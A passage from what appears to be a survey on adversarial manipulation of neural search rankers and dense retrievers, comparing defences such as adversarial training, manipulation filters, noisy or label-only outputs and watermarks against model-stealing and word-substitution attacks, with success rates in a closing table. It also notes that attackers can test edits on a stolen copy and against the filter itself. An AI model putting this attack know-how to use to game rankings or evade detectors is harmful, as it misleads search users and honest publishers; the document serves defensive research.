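| Query added | 4.3% | 1.3% | 3.1% | 0.03% |

Adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage counted as a success if it raised the passage's score at all. Adding the query to an irrelevant passage counted only if the passage then ranked first. This is a much harder test than the one in *Order-Disorder*, where reaching the top 50 was enough.

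Hardening made the reranker almost immune to inserted text, but a long search for word changes still nearly always succeeded. Each step of that search scored up to 256 versions of the passage, so the gradient attack needed about 39,000 scores for a single passage against the hardened reranker, up from about 16,000. An attacker could not run that many tests on a web search engine by publishing new versions of a page, but could easily run them on a stolen copy. Hardening a ranker may therefore make a faithful copy more valuable to an attacker, especially if the copy also inherits some of the robustness.

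A provider also has to train against each kind of attack it expects. Training the reranker only on inserted text cut the success rate of added sentences to 0.2%, but the gradient attack then succeeded every time and needed fewer steps than before.

A defence need not worsen rankings for honest users. The combined training slightly raised average ranking quality, from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker. But when Liu and colleagues trained a BERT reranker on altered word vectors alone, its nDCG@10 fell from 71.0 to 66.8. The adversarially trained image classifiers of Hong and colleagues lost 10 to 20 points of accuracy.

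### Filtering altered text

A filter works outside the ranker and removes or demotes pages that appear manipulated. It can check for repeated keywords, improbable wording or bad grammar, or use a classifier trained on known attacks. Filters work best on crude edits. The detector in *Order-Disorder* caught most inserted queries, but at the same threshold it missed most edits designed using a copy of the ranker. It may have nothing to detect when the edit is a single well-chosen word.

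The classifier in the EMPRA experiments flagged 22% of the passages that nobody had altered, so filtering with it would harm honest writers. A search engine that removed that many legitimate pages would be useless, so a real filter would need a much stricter threshold for flagging pages and would miss more attacks. Demoting suspicious pages slightly, or checking only the high-ranking ones more closely, would do less harm. An attacker who knows the filter can run it alongside the copied ranker and keep only edits that work against both.

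### Defences for each type of output

| What the provider reveals | Defence | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Watermark in the vectors | Copied embedding models | Can identify a copy but does not prevent attacks |
| Embeddings | Base model that is hard to guess | Advice only | Unknown |
| Scores or probabilities | Return only the label | Text classifiers | Attack success on AG News fell from 47.5% to 33.0% |
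| Scores or probabilities | Moderate noise for everyone | Text classifiers | Attack success fell to 35.4% on AG News but did not fall on one set of reviews |
| Scores or probabilities | Calibrated noise for suspects | Image classifiers and language models | Worse copies, unless the thief can average repeated answers; attacks not tested |
| Scores or probabilities | Nasty teacher | Image classifiers | Worse students, but later work got round it |
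| Ordered list | Altered lists (GRO) | Recommender systems | Worse copies; attacks not tested |
| Top few results | Shorter list | Dense retriever | No protection when the thief resubmitted results as queries |
| A small downloadable model | Dissimilar gradients | Image classifiers | Large drop in transfer on CIFAR-10, small drop on ImageNet |
| Any of these | Averaging over masked text | Reranker and dense retriever | Fewer successful attacks, but an unsound guarantee and many more computations |
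| Any of these | Combined adversarial training | Reranker and dense retriever | Little success for inserted text; word changes took more steps but usually worked |
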